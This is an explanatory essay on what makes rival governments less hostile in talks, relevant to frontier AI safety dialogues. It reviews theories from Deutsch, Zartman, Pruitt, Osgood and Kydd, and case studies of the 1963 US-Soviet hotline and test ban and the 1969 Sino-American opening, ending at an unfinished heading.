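# When rival states become less hostile in talks about advanced AI

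## Hostile orientation and the four conditions said to change it

Governments that regard each other as enemies sometimes negotiate about a danger that threatens both. The United States and the Soviet Union did so over nuclear weapons, and since 2023 Chinese and Western officials and scientists have done so over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A safety dialogue consists of talks between states about preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI. It does not include talks about trade in AI, even when the same ministers hold them. Some talks between enemies lead to arrangements that work for decades, while others collapse at the first quarrel. Social psychologists and political scientists have studied such differences since the Second World War, and much of their work concerns what makes a hostile party change its stance.

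A hostile orientation is a settled expectation that the other side means harm, together with a readiness to treat its losses as one's own gains. For example, a man parks a foot over the line in the driveway he shares with a neighbour. She takes this as a provocation, and would still do so if he explained that he had been unloading a piano. A week later she is pleased that he got a parking ticket in town, although she gains nothing from it. Neighbours can disagree about where the line runs without this kind of hostility, and most boundary disputes don't involve it.

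Four conditions for changing a hostile orientation recur in the literature. The party must be motivated to change, recognise the harm hostility does, have evidence of the other side's good faith, and see gains from a better relationship. Suppose two neighbours are fighting over a shared driveway. One becomes motivated to change when she has a new baby and wants the shouting to stop. She recognises the harm when she adds up her lawyer's bills and notices that the other neighbour installed a camera because of the floodlight she put up to protect her car. He gives evidence of good faith if he moves his fence back at his own expense before either of them has signed anything. She sees a gain when a builder offers to resurface the whole drive for much less than the two halves would cost separately.

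Motivation and awareness can each exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A person can be tired of a quarrel without realizing that her own conduct keeps it going, and someone else may know exactly how much harm the quarrel does and think it worth continuing.

### Deutsch on adversaries

The American social psychologist Morton Deutsch listed all four conditions, or very nearly, in "On Producing Change in an Adversary", a Cold War essay reprinted in Coleman and Deutsch (2015), *Morton Deutsch*. He asked whether the Communists were "incorrigible or corrigible", and under the title "Changing a Hostile Orientation" he discussed the motivation to change, the adversary's awareness of the effects of its behaviour, new experiences that facilitate change, and the perception of gains from a new orientation.

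The list matches Deutsch's headings only loosely in two places. The effects of a party's behaviour include the burdens on that party, but also the effects on the other side, as when the floodlight led to the camera. "New experiences" is broader still, since it would include a joint scientific project or a long visit. Narrowing it to evidence of good faith owes more to later work on trust than to Deutsch. The outline of the list is therefore Deutsch's, but much of its content comes from other people. Deutsch followed his four headings with a part on "Changing Ourselves", which dealt among other things with the roots of American defensiveness. He evidently thought hostility should be corrected in one's own side as well as in the enemy.

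The essay grew out of a long programme of research on cooperation and competition, which Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions that Promote a More Just, Peaceful, and Sustainable World*, traced to Deutsch's doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1940s. Deutsch started from how people see their goals as linked, cooperatively if one party's success helps the other and competitively if it hurts the other. He tested the difference on groups of students in introductory psychology courses. In half of the classes, group members competed for grades on a curve; in the other half, every member received the group's average. Quarrels broke out in both kinds of group, but the students who competed treated them as fights to win and became defensive, while those who shared a grade treated them as problems getting in the way of the work.

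Deutsch drew his "crude law of social relations" from nearly a decade of further experiments at Columbia University. According to this law, the effects that a type of relationship produces also tend to produce that type of relationship. Competition, for example, leads to suspicion, poor communication and threats, which in turn lead to competition. Coleman describes this as a reinforcing feedback loop, and it helps explain why a hostile orientation can outlast the dispute that started it.

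In *The Prevention of World War III*, an essay in the same collection, Deutsch applied the idea to the superpowers and listed nine features of what he called a malignant process. They include a win-or-lose orientation, misperception, self-fulfilling prophecies and, first on the list, an anarchic social situation, meaning one without a common authority to keep order. This lack of authority is the biggest difference between the classroom and world politics, because the students had a teacher whose grading rule affected how they behaved, and rival governments have no one in that position. Deutsch did try his methods on officials. At a 1961 meeting during the Berlin crisis, he had the deputy Soviet ambassador and an American under-secretary of state swap roles and argue each other's case. Coleman credits discussions of this kind with helping to lower tension between the superpowers, but he was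 writing an admiring memorial article and offers no evidence that would separate their effect from that of other events at the time.

Anarchy also produces the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither intends harm. Deutsch (2025), in *Preventing Armageddon in the 21st Century*, a posthumous reprint, reported that psychological experiments suggest that a party that tries to increase its security without regard for the other side's tends to defeat its own purpose. He concluded that military superiority is dangerous as well as inferiority, because superiority frightens the weaker side or tempts the stronger one. Once a security dilemma is under way, each side has real evidence of the other's preparations, and a hostile orientation becomes a fairly reasonable interpretation of that evidence.

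### Ripeness and readiness

The crude law explains why hostility lasts much better than it explains why hostility sometimes stops. In *Ripeness*, the political scientist I. William Zartman (2000) argued that a conflict is ripe for negotiation when both parties perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. In such a stalemate, the deadlock hurts both sides and neither can win by escalating. The parties don't need a particular settlement in mind to perceive a way out, as long as each senses that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one.

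El Salvador's civil war illustrates the mechanism. In November 1989 the FMLN rebels launched the largest offensive of the war and entered the capital, but they could not dislodge the government or set off a popular uprising. The country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later said that negotiation became conceivable at this point because both sides had discovered at the same time that they could not win. Opponents can also negotiate before they suffer on that scale. Zartman pointed out that South Africa's white government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 more because they saw a catastrophe coming than because of present casualties.

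Ripeness depends on the parties' perceptions. If they do not recognise a deadlock, the moment is unripe, even if outsiders find the evidence overwhelming. Zartman claimed only that ripeness is necessary for negotiations to begin. It does not guarantee that anyone will seize the moment, let alone that the talks will succeed.

Zartman's own account has two serious difficulties. First, pain can make a party less willing to compromise. During the hostage crisis of 1979–1981, American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iranian leaders took it as proof that the United States had not repented, and therefore as a reason to hold out. An admission of fault by the enemy may influence such a party more than further pressure would. Zartman acknowledged this limit and had no tidy remedy for it. Second, the theory is of little use to people who want to prevent a conflict from getting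 worse, because it implies that they would have to escalate the conflict until it hurt. This makes the ripe moment, in Zartman's phrase, "the godchild of brinkmanship". Anyone who hopes that governments will agree on how to handle a major AI accident before the first one happens has reason to be discouraged by this.

Besides the hurting stalemate, Zartman described a "mutually enticing opportunity", a prospect attractive enough to draw parties into talks even if the conflict is not hurting them much, though he found few real examples. Such a prospect is mainly useful once talks have begun. Costs may push parties into a negotiation, he argued, but the result is likely to be an unstable truce unless the negotiators then develop a more attractive future. On this view, awareness of costs mainly helps to start talks and perceived gains mainly help to produce a stable agreement, so a case in which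 talks open and then stall need not be evidence against both.

The psychologist Dean Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, replaced ripeness, a joint state of both parties, with readiness, which each party has to some degree. Readiness depends on a party's motivation to end the conflict and on its optimism, the belief that talks will lead to an agreement both sides can accept. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, explained that motivation grows when a party sees that it is not winning and that the conflict brings intolerable costs or risks. Pruitt also identified pressure from powerful third parties as a common source of readiness. The more readiness a party has, the more likely it is to propose or accept negotiation, and starting exploratory contacts takes less readiness than starting formal talks.

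The change is useful for studying governments because one may be far readier than the other. In *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, Cantekin (2016) recommends using readiness theory to analyse each party separately, then ripeness theory to analyse how the two coordinate.

Optimism depends partly on believing that the other side is acting in good faith. Pruitt traced optimism in three conflicts: between Israel and the Palestinians before the Oslo agreement of 1993, in South Africa under apartheid, and in Northern Ireland before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. In all three, it came mainly from secret, informal contacts, through which each side developed "working trust", a conviction that the other was serious about ending the conflict and would make concessions to do so. Working trust doesn't require either side to like the other or see it as a friend.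 Each conflict also had at least one additional secret channel with different people at both ends, and hearing the same message through both channels made it more credible.

The contacts differed greatly in warmth and length. The participants near Oslo and the South Africans who met in England talked face to face and became friendly. The head of the white South African delegation told his wife that he would trust his counterpart with his life. The parties in Northern Ireland never met during this phase. Sinn Féin and the British government communicated through a chain of intermediaries for about nine years. The preliminary meetings near Oslo lasted roughly four months, and the South African contacts lasted three years.

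Pruitt's explanation rests on what the parties needed from each other. White South African leaders needed the African National Congress (ANC) to calm the townships and persuade the world to lift sanctions. ANC leaders needed white cooperation to reach a democratic order, since they could not win by force. Each side depended positively on the other, meaning that it needed the other's active help. The British government, by contrast, needed Sinn Féin and the Irish Republican Army only to stop attacking. Rivals in AI would likewise gain less from an agreement merely to refrain from harming each other than from one under which each supplies something the other lacks, such as warning of an accident.

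Pruitt noted that the IRA's campaign had been bloodier than the other two, which might account for some of the coldness, but three cases are too few to show how much. Positive dependence also may not last. After the final agreement, the Palestine Liberation Organization no longer depended on Israel in the same way, and Pruitt suggests that this may be why it did not deliver what Israel had expected. *Reconstructing ripeness I* (Coleman, Hacking and colleagues, 2008) is more sceptical, treating ripeness theory as a useful starting point with limited power to explain intractable conflicts.

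### Osgood's small steps

Secret channels require someone on each side who is already willing to use them. The American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted a way to begin without that willingness. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one government start taking steps to reduce tension on its own and continue for a while whether or not the rival responded. He called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT.

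It works roughly as follows. A government announces that it intends to reduce tension, then announces a small concession with a date and carries it out on schedule. It invites its rival to reciprocate but does not make the step conditional on a response. Every step must leave the government able to defend itself and to retaliate, and where possible the rival should be able to verify it. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds firmly to that act and then resumes its concessions.

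Osgood directly addressed how a state can show good faith. He accepted that words between enemies are weak evidence of it and hoped that a consistent pattern of deeds would be stronger evidence. Others have since tested this idea in laboratories and against the thaw between Moscow and Washington in 1963. Its weakness is that a government with bad intentions can also make a concession that is small enough to be safe, perhaps to lull its rival. Osgood answered that a long series of concessions is harder to fake than a single one, but how much harder depends on quantities he did not specify.

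### Trust as a threshold

The political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied the missing arithmetic. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) he treated trust as a belief about the other side: the probability that it prefers to return cooperation and will not exploit it. The simplest version of the problem has two states, each of which either cooperates or does not, and four payoffs to the state that is deciding:

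- R, if both cooperate;
- T, if it exploits a rival that cooperates;
- P, if neither cooperates;
- S, if it cooperates and the rival exploits it.

Suppose that the state ranks R above T, so that it would honestly prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. It still does not know what the rival will do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival's cooperation. Cooperating then brings pR + (1 − p)S on average, and holding back brings pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation is the better choice when the former is at least as large as the latter, and rearranging the terms gives

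p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's cooperation at which cooperating is worth the risk. If R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = −3, the top of the fraction is 1 − (−3) = 4 and the bottom is (3 − 2) + 4 = 5, so the threshold is 0.8. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate expects a payoff of 0.6 from cooperating and 1.6 from holding back. It therefore holds back, even though it wants cooperation and thinks the rival probably does too. If the rival reasons the same way, the security dilemma keeps two well-meaning states in a contest that neither prefers.

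The four conditions fit this inequality rather well, although this is an interpretation and not something Kydd set out to show. A hostile state takes pleasure in its rival's loss, which raises T. If T rises from 2 to 4 in the example, exploiting beats cooperating and the threshold exceeds 1, so no amount of trust will help. Motivation to change means, at the least, that R is again greater than T. Awareness of costs lowers P, the value placed on continued rivalry, and changing P from 1 to −1 lowers the threshold to about 0.67. A larger perceived gain raises R, and changing R from 3 to 6 instead lowers the threshold to 0.5. Reliable ways of catching a cheat early would also lower it by making S less painful. Evidence of good faith raises p and leaves the threshold unchanged.

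In Zartman's account, a hurting stalemate changes the parties' situation, as they see it, from a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, a comparison he kept in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007). In chicken, deadlock is the worst outcome, worse than giving way, but each player would still do best by exploiting the other. A painful enough deadlock can therefore lead a party to negotiate even if it has no good faith. This is one reason to assess motivation and good faith separately in a real case.

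A costly signal should change p because it is an act that a state with good intentions would accept and one with bad intentions would avoid. Suppose, for simplicity, that a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will not, and that belief that a rival is trustworthy starts at 0.6. Trustworthy states make a certain concession 90% of the time and untrustworthy states 30% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 60 are trustworthy and 54 of them make the concession, while 40 are untrustworthy and 12 of them make it. Of the 66 rivals that make the concession, 54 are trustworthy, so belief should rise to 54/66, or about 0.82, just over the threshold of 0.8. Regardless of its wording, a promise that both types make equally often leaves belief at 0.6.

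If the rival does not make the concession, the belief that it is trustworthy falls to about 0.18, because most trustworthy states would have made it.

The same calculation gives some support to Osgood's series of concessions. From a starting belief of 0.3, one such concession raises belief to 0.56, a second to 0.79 and a third to 0.92, provided that each is an independent test of intentions. The series can fail once untrustworthy governments learn that this concession earns trust, because more of them will then make it. If 60% of them do so instead of 30%, a single concession raises belief from 0.6 to only 0.69, and the cautious state continues to hold back. These percentages are invented, but officials argue about the same quantities without numbers when they ask whether an enemy who meant harm would have done the same thing.

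### Five meanings of success

Whether the conditions "work" depends on what they are supposed to produce. Zartman's theory concerns the opening of negotiations, and he complained that critics kept faulting it for not predicting how they end. Kriesberg (2015), in *Negotiating Conflict Transformations*, observed that many conflicts are never resolved at all, though their destructive intensity may fall. At least five outcomes can pass for success in talks between rivals:

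1. Talks take place.
2. The talks survive a shock, such as a military incident or a new round of sanctions.
3. An agreed procedure works when someone uses it. A crisis telephone line passes this test if an official with authority picks up.
4. A state limits its own conduct, for instance by giving up a weapon it could have built.
5. Officials come to see the rival's intentions differently.

The scale was devised for this reference, and its outcomes need not occur in order. A government may restrain itself because confrontation would harm its own interests, without thinking any better of its rival, and a few officials may change their minds years before policy changes. *Conflict Transformation* (2008) supports separating these outcomes by distinguishing behavioural changes in a conflict, such as a shift away from coercion, from subjective changes, which concern attitudes. Only the fifth outcome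 is strictly a change in hostile orientation. It is also the hardest to observe, because officials have reasons to feign a change of attitude and sometimes to hide a real one.

### Circular evidence and missing cases

Motivation, awareness and the other conditions are states of mind, so explanations that rely on them can easily become circular. If the only evidence that two governments wanted an agreement is that they reached one, then their wanting it can't explain why they reached it. No outcome could prove such an explanation wrong, so it explains nothing.

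Several critics have accused ripeness theory of identifying a moment as ripe only because talks followed. Zartman replied that researchers can identify ripeness without knowing whether talks followed, by looking at what leaders say about pain and deadlock, and at casualty figures and other costs. His reply is sound in principle, but some of his best evidence comes from diplomats' memoirs. Chester Crocker, who mediated between Angola, Cuba and South Africa, identified the second half of 1987 as the moment when the situation "ripened", but he did so in a 1992 book, after the parties had signed. Zartman also conceded that the theory does not predict when a party will stop trying to break out of a deadlock and accept it. A fairer test would use records from before the talks, such as minutes, budgets, intelligence assessments or private letters. Researchers would decide from these whether each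 condition held, and only then look at the outcome.

Pruitt openly took a related risk by using readiness theory, along with other theories, to pick out the important events in two of his cases. Events selected with the help of a theory cannot then serve as independent evidence for it, so he fairly called the work exploratory and its conclusions speculative.

His three conflicts also all ended in negotiation. Suppose that eight of twenty rivalries led to talks, and that the parties in all eight had found the conflict very damaging. If ten of the other twelve pairs found it just as damaging but never talked, then damage does little to distinguish the rivals who talk from those who don't. If only two of the twelve did, it distinguishes them very well. A researcher who studies only the eight that led to talks cannot tell which is true.

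Zartman's and Pruitt's claims need different evidence to test them. Zartman claims that ripeness is necessary, so a single serious negotiation that began without it would refute him, and successful cases are the place to look for one. Pruitt claims that more readiness makes negotiation more likely. Testing that requires a comparison with parties who had little readiness, or who had plenty and still did not negotiate. Failed talks can help with this comparison, as can treaties that one party signed and then broke. Rivals who never met at all are the hardest to include because they seldom leave a record of deciding not to talk.

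## Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, 1962–1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two governments seemed close to war. A year later they had a direct communications link, a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test, and an agreement in principle to trade in wheat. People often cite this as a case of fear making enemies less hostile, so it is a natural test of whether awareness of the harm a conflict could do has that effect. The two sides had discussed both the link and the test ban before the crisis without agreeing on either, so their talks before and after it can be compared.

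During the crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had no quick way of reaching each other. As Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*, messages sent through diplomatic channels sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Soviet intentions.

Both leaders later talked about how close they had come to war. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled Kennedy saying that the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war had been between one in three and even. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that of course he had been frightened, and that it would have been insane not to be. Both remarks are imperfect evidence, because Sorensen published his recollection in 1965, after Kennedy's death, and Khrushchev was answering Chinese taunts that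 he had lost his nerve. The two governments' actions over the following months are better evidence of whether fear changed anything.

### The direct link

American negotiators included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft that July. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet provision was inseparable from the rest of Moscow's disarmament programme, on which the two sides were not close to agreement.

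On 12 December 1962, less than two months after the crisis, American diplomats again proposed the direct communications link, this time as a measure the two sides could adopt on its own. The Soviet government accepted on 5 April 1963, both governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link went into service on 30 August. The idea had hardly changed since the previous summer, but Moscow no longer required the rest of the package. The crisis is the obvious explanation, and the American paper of December supports it, since the paper was about war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication.

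The hotline between Moscow and Washington carried text between teletype machines, and the red telephone of popular legend never existed. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that officials rejected a voice line because leaders would have had to rely on hurried translation, while a written message gave them time to read carefully before answering. The hotline still cut communication time between the two leaders from hours to minutes.

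The hotline did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. It would have been as useful to a government with hostile plans as to a peaceful one, so agreeing to it did little to show that either side's intentions were peaceful. Miller describes its use in June 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war. The leaders exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link to threaten military action, and President Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Other pairs of rivals, including Washington and Beijing, have since set up similar lines.

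### From the speech to the treaty

The test ban took longer. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited the declassified American documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, find that the Cuban crisis increased both sides' interest in a ban. Yet talks in early 1963 broke down over inspections, and until late spring Khrushchev refused to consider a ban that left out underground tests, though Washington had suggested one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. For more than half a year after the crisis, both governments kept their earlier positions even though they had reason to fear a nuclear war.

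Private messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, helped to reopen the question of a test ban. On 10 June 1963, in a graduation speech in Washington, *American University Commencement* (1963), Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union. He spoke of the 20 million or more Soviet citizens who had died in the Second World War and of a cycle in which "suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other". He announced that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow and, "to make clear our good faith", declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not.

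Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's commencement speech at American University in full, including its complaints about Soviet propaganda, and the authorities greatly reduced their jamming of Western radio broadcasts. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt. It attracted rather little attention in the United States, according to American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech*.

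On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he could accept a limited ban on nuclear tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and the American Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In October, after a poor Soviet harvest, Kennedy allowed American dealers to sell wheat to the Soviet Union.

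### Osgood's proposal on trial

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these months as a partial trial of Osgood's proposal for small unilateral concessions. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric testing fits Osgood's rules well because he announced it publicly, could reverse it, and did not weaken American forces' ability to retaliate. Moscow responded with gestures of its own, and larger agreements followed.

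Etzioni acknowledged that the early gestures involved little sacrifice. The United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and would need time to analyse the results, so it gave up little by pausing. Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, which he would probably have ended anyway. Etzioni took this as evidence that psychological gestures can reduce tension even without real military sacrifice. In signalling theory, though, a gesture should hardly change a careful observer's mind if a hostile government could make it just as easily. Either the two leaders gave these gestures too much weight, or something else was moving them towards agreement.

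The order of events also weakens Etzioni's reading. The Soviet government accepted the direct link two months before the speech, so that can't have been a reply to it. Khrushchev had also agreed to the Moscow talks beforehand, since Kennedy announced them in the speech. The publication of the speech, the reduced jamming and perhaps the shift to a limited ban can plausibly count as responses. The Soviet Union had also begun its own unilateral halt to testing in March 1958, which grew into a joint moratorium and ended when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. American officials therefore had recent reason to doubt the value of a declared pause.

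The thaw slowed in the autumn. Etzioni attributed this to concern among officials in Washington that public hopes were too high, West German objections to further accommodation, and the approaching election year. A later commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that he overlooked initiatives that continued under President Johnson. It includes reciprocal cuts in fissile material production, defence budgets and front-line troops in Central Europe among the steps of the period. These cuts are better evidence for Osgood's theory than the gestures of June because they affected military resources.

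One episode cannot show what would have happened without the speech. Laboratory experiments can make that kind of comparison, though with much smaller stakes. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in the 1970s and ran many of the experiments himself. Usually, a student plays repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. The experimenter sets the partner's moves in advance. After a period of conflict, the partner announces that they will cooperate, then does so. The experimenter compares the student's response with the responses of students whose partners use another strategy, such as copying the student's last move. Lindskold found that, on the whole, announced concessions drew more cooperation.

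One experiment tested the wording of the announcement. After the tenth round, some students received a handwritten note from their partner that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note that promised cooperation unconditionally, on the grounds that both players had to cooperate to earn the most points. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise increased it more, particularly in the last block of rounds, when the partner cooperated every time and was easiest to exploit. A plausible reason is that a player who meant to take advantage would not have kept cooperating at that risk, so keeping the promise gave evidence of good faith that the note alone could not.

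Kennedy's pledge fell between the two notes. He stopped testing first, without waiting for a Soviet promise, but kept the right to resume if anyone else tested. The experiments make it more believable that such a step could help. They can't show that it did in 1963, because the students played for points, saw each other's moves after every round, and had no generals or allies to satisfy and no third player like China.

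### Shared interests and visible tests

A simpler explanation of the 1963 agreements is that they served both states' interests, whether or not either state's attitude had changed. Kennedy came close to this view when he said that hostile nations could be relied on to keep "only those treaty obligations, which are in their own interest".

Kennedy wanted above all to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and his advisers worried most about China. If China built a bomb anyway, a test ban would at least isolate it. Soviet leaders were more concerned about West Germany, but their own dispute with China was reaching a crisis that summer. While Khrushchev negotiated with the West, Deng Xiaoping attacked Soviet policy in parallel talks. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suggested in a telegram of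 18 July, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev wanted to leave China as nearly as possible the only country refusing to cooperate.

This explains the timing better than Cuba does. The memory of the crisis was presumably no stronger in July 1963 than in January, when the talks were deadlocked, whereas relations between Moscow and Beijing had worsened. But Harriman was guessing at motives. Khrushchev showed no interest in American hints about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

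The treaty also required little trust, because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside the testing state's territory. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, scientists from both sides had studied how to detect explosions using air sampling, sound waves, seismic signals and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But someone might still have to visit the site to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev said in July 1963 that a limited ban was feasible because it avoided the problem of inspections.

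Moscow and Washington needed less trust to agree to the Limited Test Ban Treaty because a government that detected its rival's test early could resume its own testing before it fell far behind. The treaty is therefore good evidence for the value of verification, but it does little to show that either side had come to trust the other.

### The ban they could not agree on

A comprehensive ban, covering underground tests as well, would have needed more trust, and the negotiators failed to agree on one. American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample one in five of the seismic events that instruments could not identify. They later thought that eight to ten would deter cheating. In a letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections and offered two or three a year. The United States and Britain proposed seven on 1 April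 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

The treaty failed over two inspections, but the exact number probably mattered less than what each side thought inspectors were for. In 1959 President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. After the failed talks of 1963, Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted to introduce spies. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His fear had a rational basis, because he had no way to give Washington evidence of Soviet good faith through inspections without the risk of also revealing Soviet weakness.

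An American mistake had already damaged confidence in the technical arguments. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that earthquakes resembling small explosions were much more common than the Geneva scientists had believed. The United States presented this finding in January 1959 as a reason for stricter controls. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned colleagues that Moscow would see this as a breach of faith, and Soviet negotiators did call the new data a diversion. Burr and Montford write that the estimate was much too high, but the work was so secret that a review did not find the error for years. The Americans were sincere, but their conduct would have looked the same to Soviet officials if they had been inventing excuses.

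On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and Harriman reported this in a telegram the same day. An official history by the American arms control agency, ACDA (2025), places the withdrawal after the treaty was complete, but the telegram is better evidence because it was written at the time.

### Underground tests and the Soviet build-up

Nuclear testing moved underground, where, according to EBSCO, it increased. A bargain within the American government made this almost certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 that the country needed energetic testing in every environment to stay ahead, and their opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They supported it only after Kennedy accepted their conditions on further testing and on better ways to monitor Soviet compliance.

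Some underground explosions released radioactive gas and particles that drifted across borders, although the treaty forbids tests that spread debris beyond the testing state's territory. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) indicate that both superpowers avoided public accusations over these possible breaches. They evidently valued the treaty more than winning the argument. The ban had also removed the harm from the arms race that ordinary people felt most directly, fallout from atmospheric tests, and with it much of the public pressure for further limits.

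Meanwhile, the Soviet Union went from roughly a hundred intercontinental missiles in 1963 to more than a thousand by the end of the decade. Shortly after the Cuban crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Some of the build-up had begun before Cuba, so the crisis can't account for all of it. But Kuznetsov's remark shows that people could conclude from the crisis that it was dangerous to be the weaker side, as well as that nuclear rivalry itself was very dangerous.

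These lessons can cancel each other out. In the earlier example, a government's trust threshold fell from 0.8 to about 0.67 when it came to see continued rivalry as worse. If a crisis also convinces the government that being exploited would be worse than it had thought, and S falls from −3 to −5, the threshold goes back up to 0.8. Whether a serious AI incident would make rival governments cooperate therefore depends partly on which of these lessons they draw from it.

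### Scoring the case

| Condition or outcome | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Partial | Both leaders wanted less danger, but neither wanted to end the rivalry |
| Awareness of costs | Strong | Moscow accepted the link by itself after Cuba |
| Evidence of good faith | Weak to moderate | The early gestures were cheap |
| Perceived gains | Strong | Both sides hoped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons |
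| Talks take place | Yes | Three governments negotiated in Moscow |
| Talks survive a shock | Partial | The link and treaty lasted, but the wider thaw slowed |
| Procedure works in use | Yes | Leaders exchanged messages over the link in 1967 |
| State limits its conduct | Partial | Atmospheric testing by the three signatories ended; the arms race did not |
| Officials see the rival differently | Little evidence | Praise for the speech did not make inspections acceptable |

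Awareness of costs scores high mainly because of the direct link, which allows an unusually clean comparison of before and after the crisis. The test ban is weaker evidence, because negotiations had begun in 1958 without any comparable crisis and came close to a result in the spring of 1960, before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations soured. Negotiators reached agreement in 1963 only after they set aside the question that required the most trust and Khrushchev had another reason to want a treaty.

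The score for survival depends on whether it measures negotiations or agreements already in place. The U-2 incident ended hopes of a test ban at the 1960 summit, but the hotline and the 1963 test ban treaty both survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. By then, neither depended much on goodwill between the governments, because the hotline needed only operators and working circuits, and each side could watch for atmospheric tests with its own instruments.

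## The American opening to China, 1969–1972

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations. Their armies had fought each other in Korea, and Washington still recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan as the government of China. Three years later, Nixon met Mao Zedong in Beijing. Each government had a more pressing conflict with someone else and hoped the other could help with it. Fear of war between the two countries mattered much less than such fear had in the US–Soviet hotline agreement of 1963. The case is therefore mainly a test of motivation and perceived gains.

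### War scare on the Soviet border

China and the Soviet Union had been allies in the 1950s but had since become enemies. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards at Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty of them. The Soviet army counter-attacked on 15 March, and Soviet radio stations broadcast veiled nuclear threats in Chinese. Six days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator cursed him as a revisionist and hung up.

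Mao asked four army marshals to reassess China's position. In July they reported that war with the United States was very unlikely and a Soviet attack possible, but they did not recommend approaching Washington. In August Chinese and Soviet troops had another serious clash, on the western part of the border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August the director of the CIA told journalists that Moscow had been asking foreign governments a similar question. According to CNA, an American research organisation, Beijing had dismissed earlier Soviet threats but now began to believe them. On 28 August the Chinese Communist Party's leaders ordered the border provinces to mobilise.

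The marshals' next report, dated 17 September, is translated in the historians Chen and Wilson's collection *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*. The marshals argued that Moscow's decision on whether to attack China depended largely on the American attitude, and that a Soviet victory over China was the last thing Washington wanted. One of them, Chen Yi, added ideas he called "wild". He suggested that China propose talks with the Americans at ministerial level or higher, without preconditions, and hold the preparatory meetings in its own embassy to keep them secret. He thought later talks could gradually settle the Taiwan question.

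Chen and Wilson caution that the Soviet threat does not fully explain the change. In autumn 1968 Beijing agreed unusually quickly to resume ambassadorial talks with the United States, and in January 1969 Mao ordered newspapers to print Nixon's inaugural address. Both decisions came before the fighting at Zhenbao, though after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which had greatly worried Mao.

### What Nixon hoped to gain

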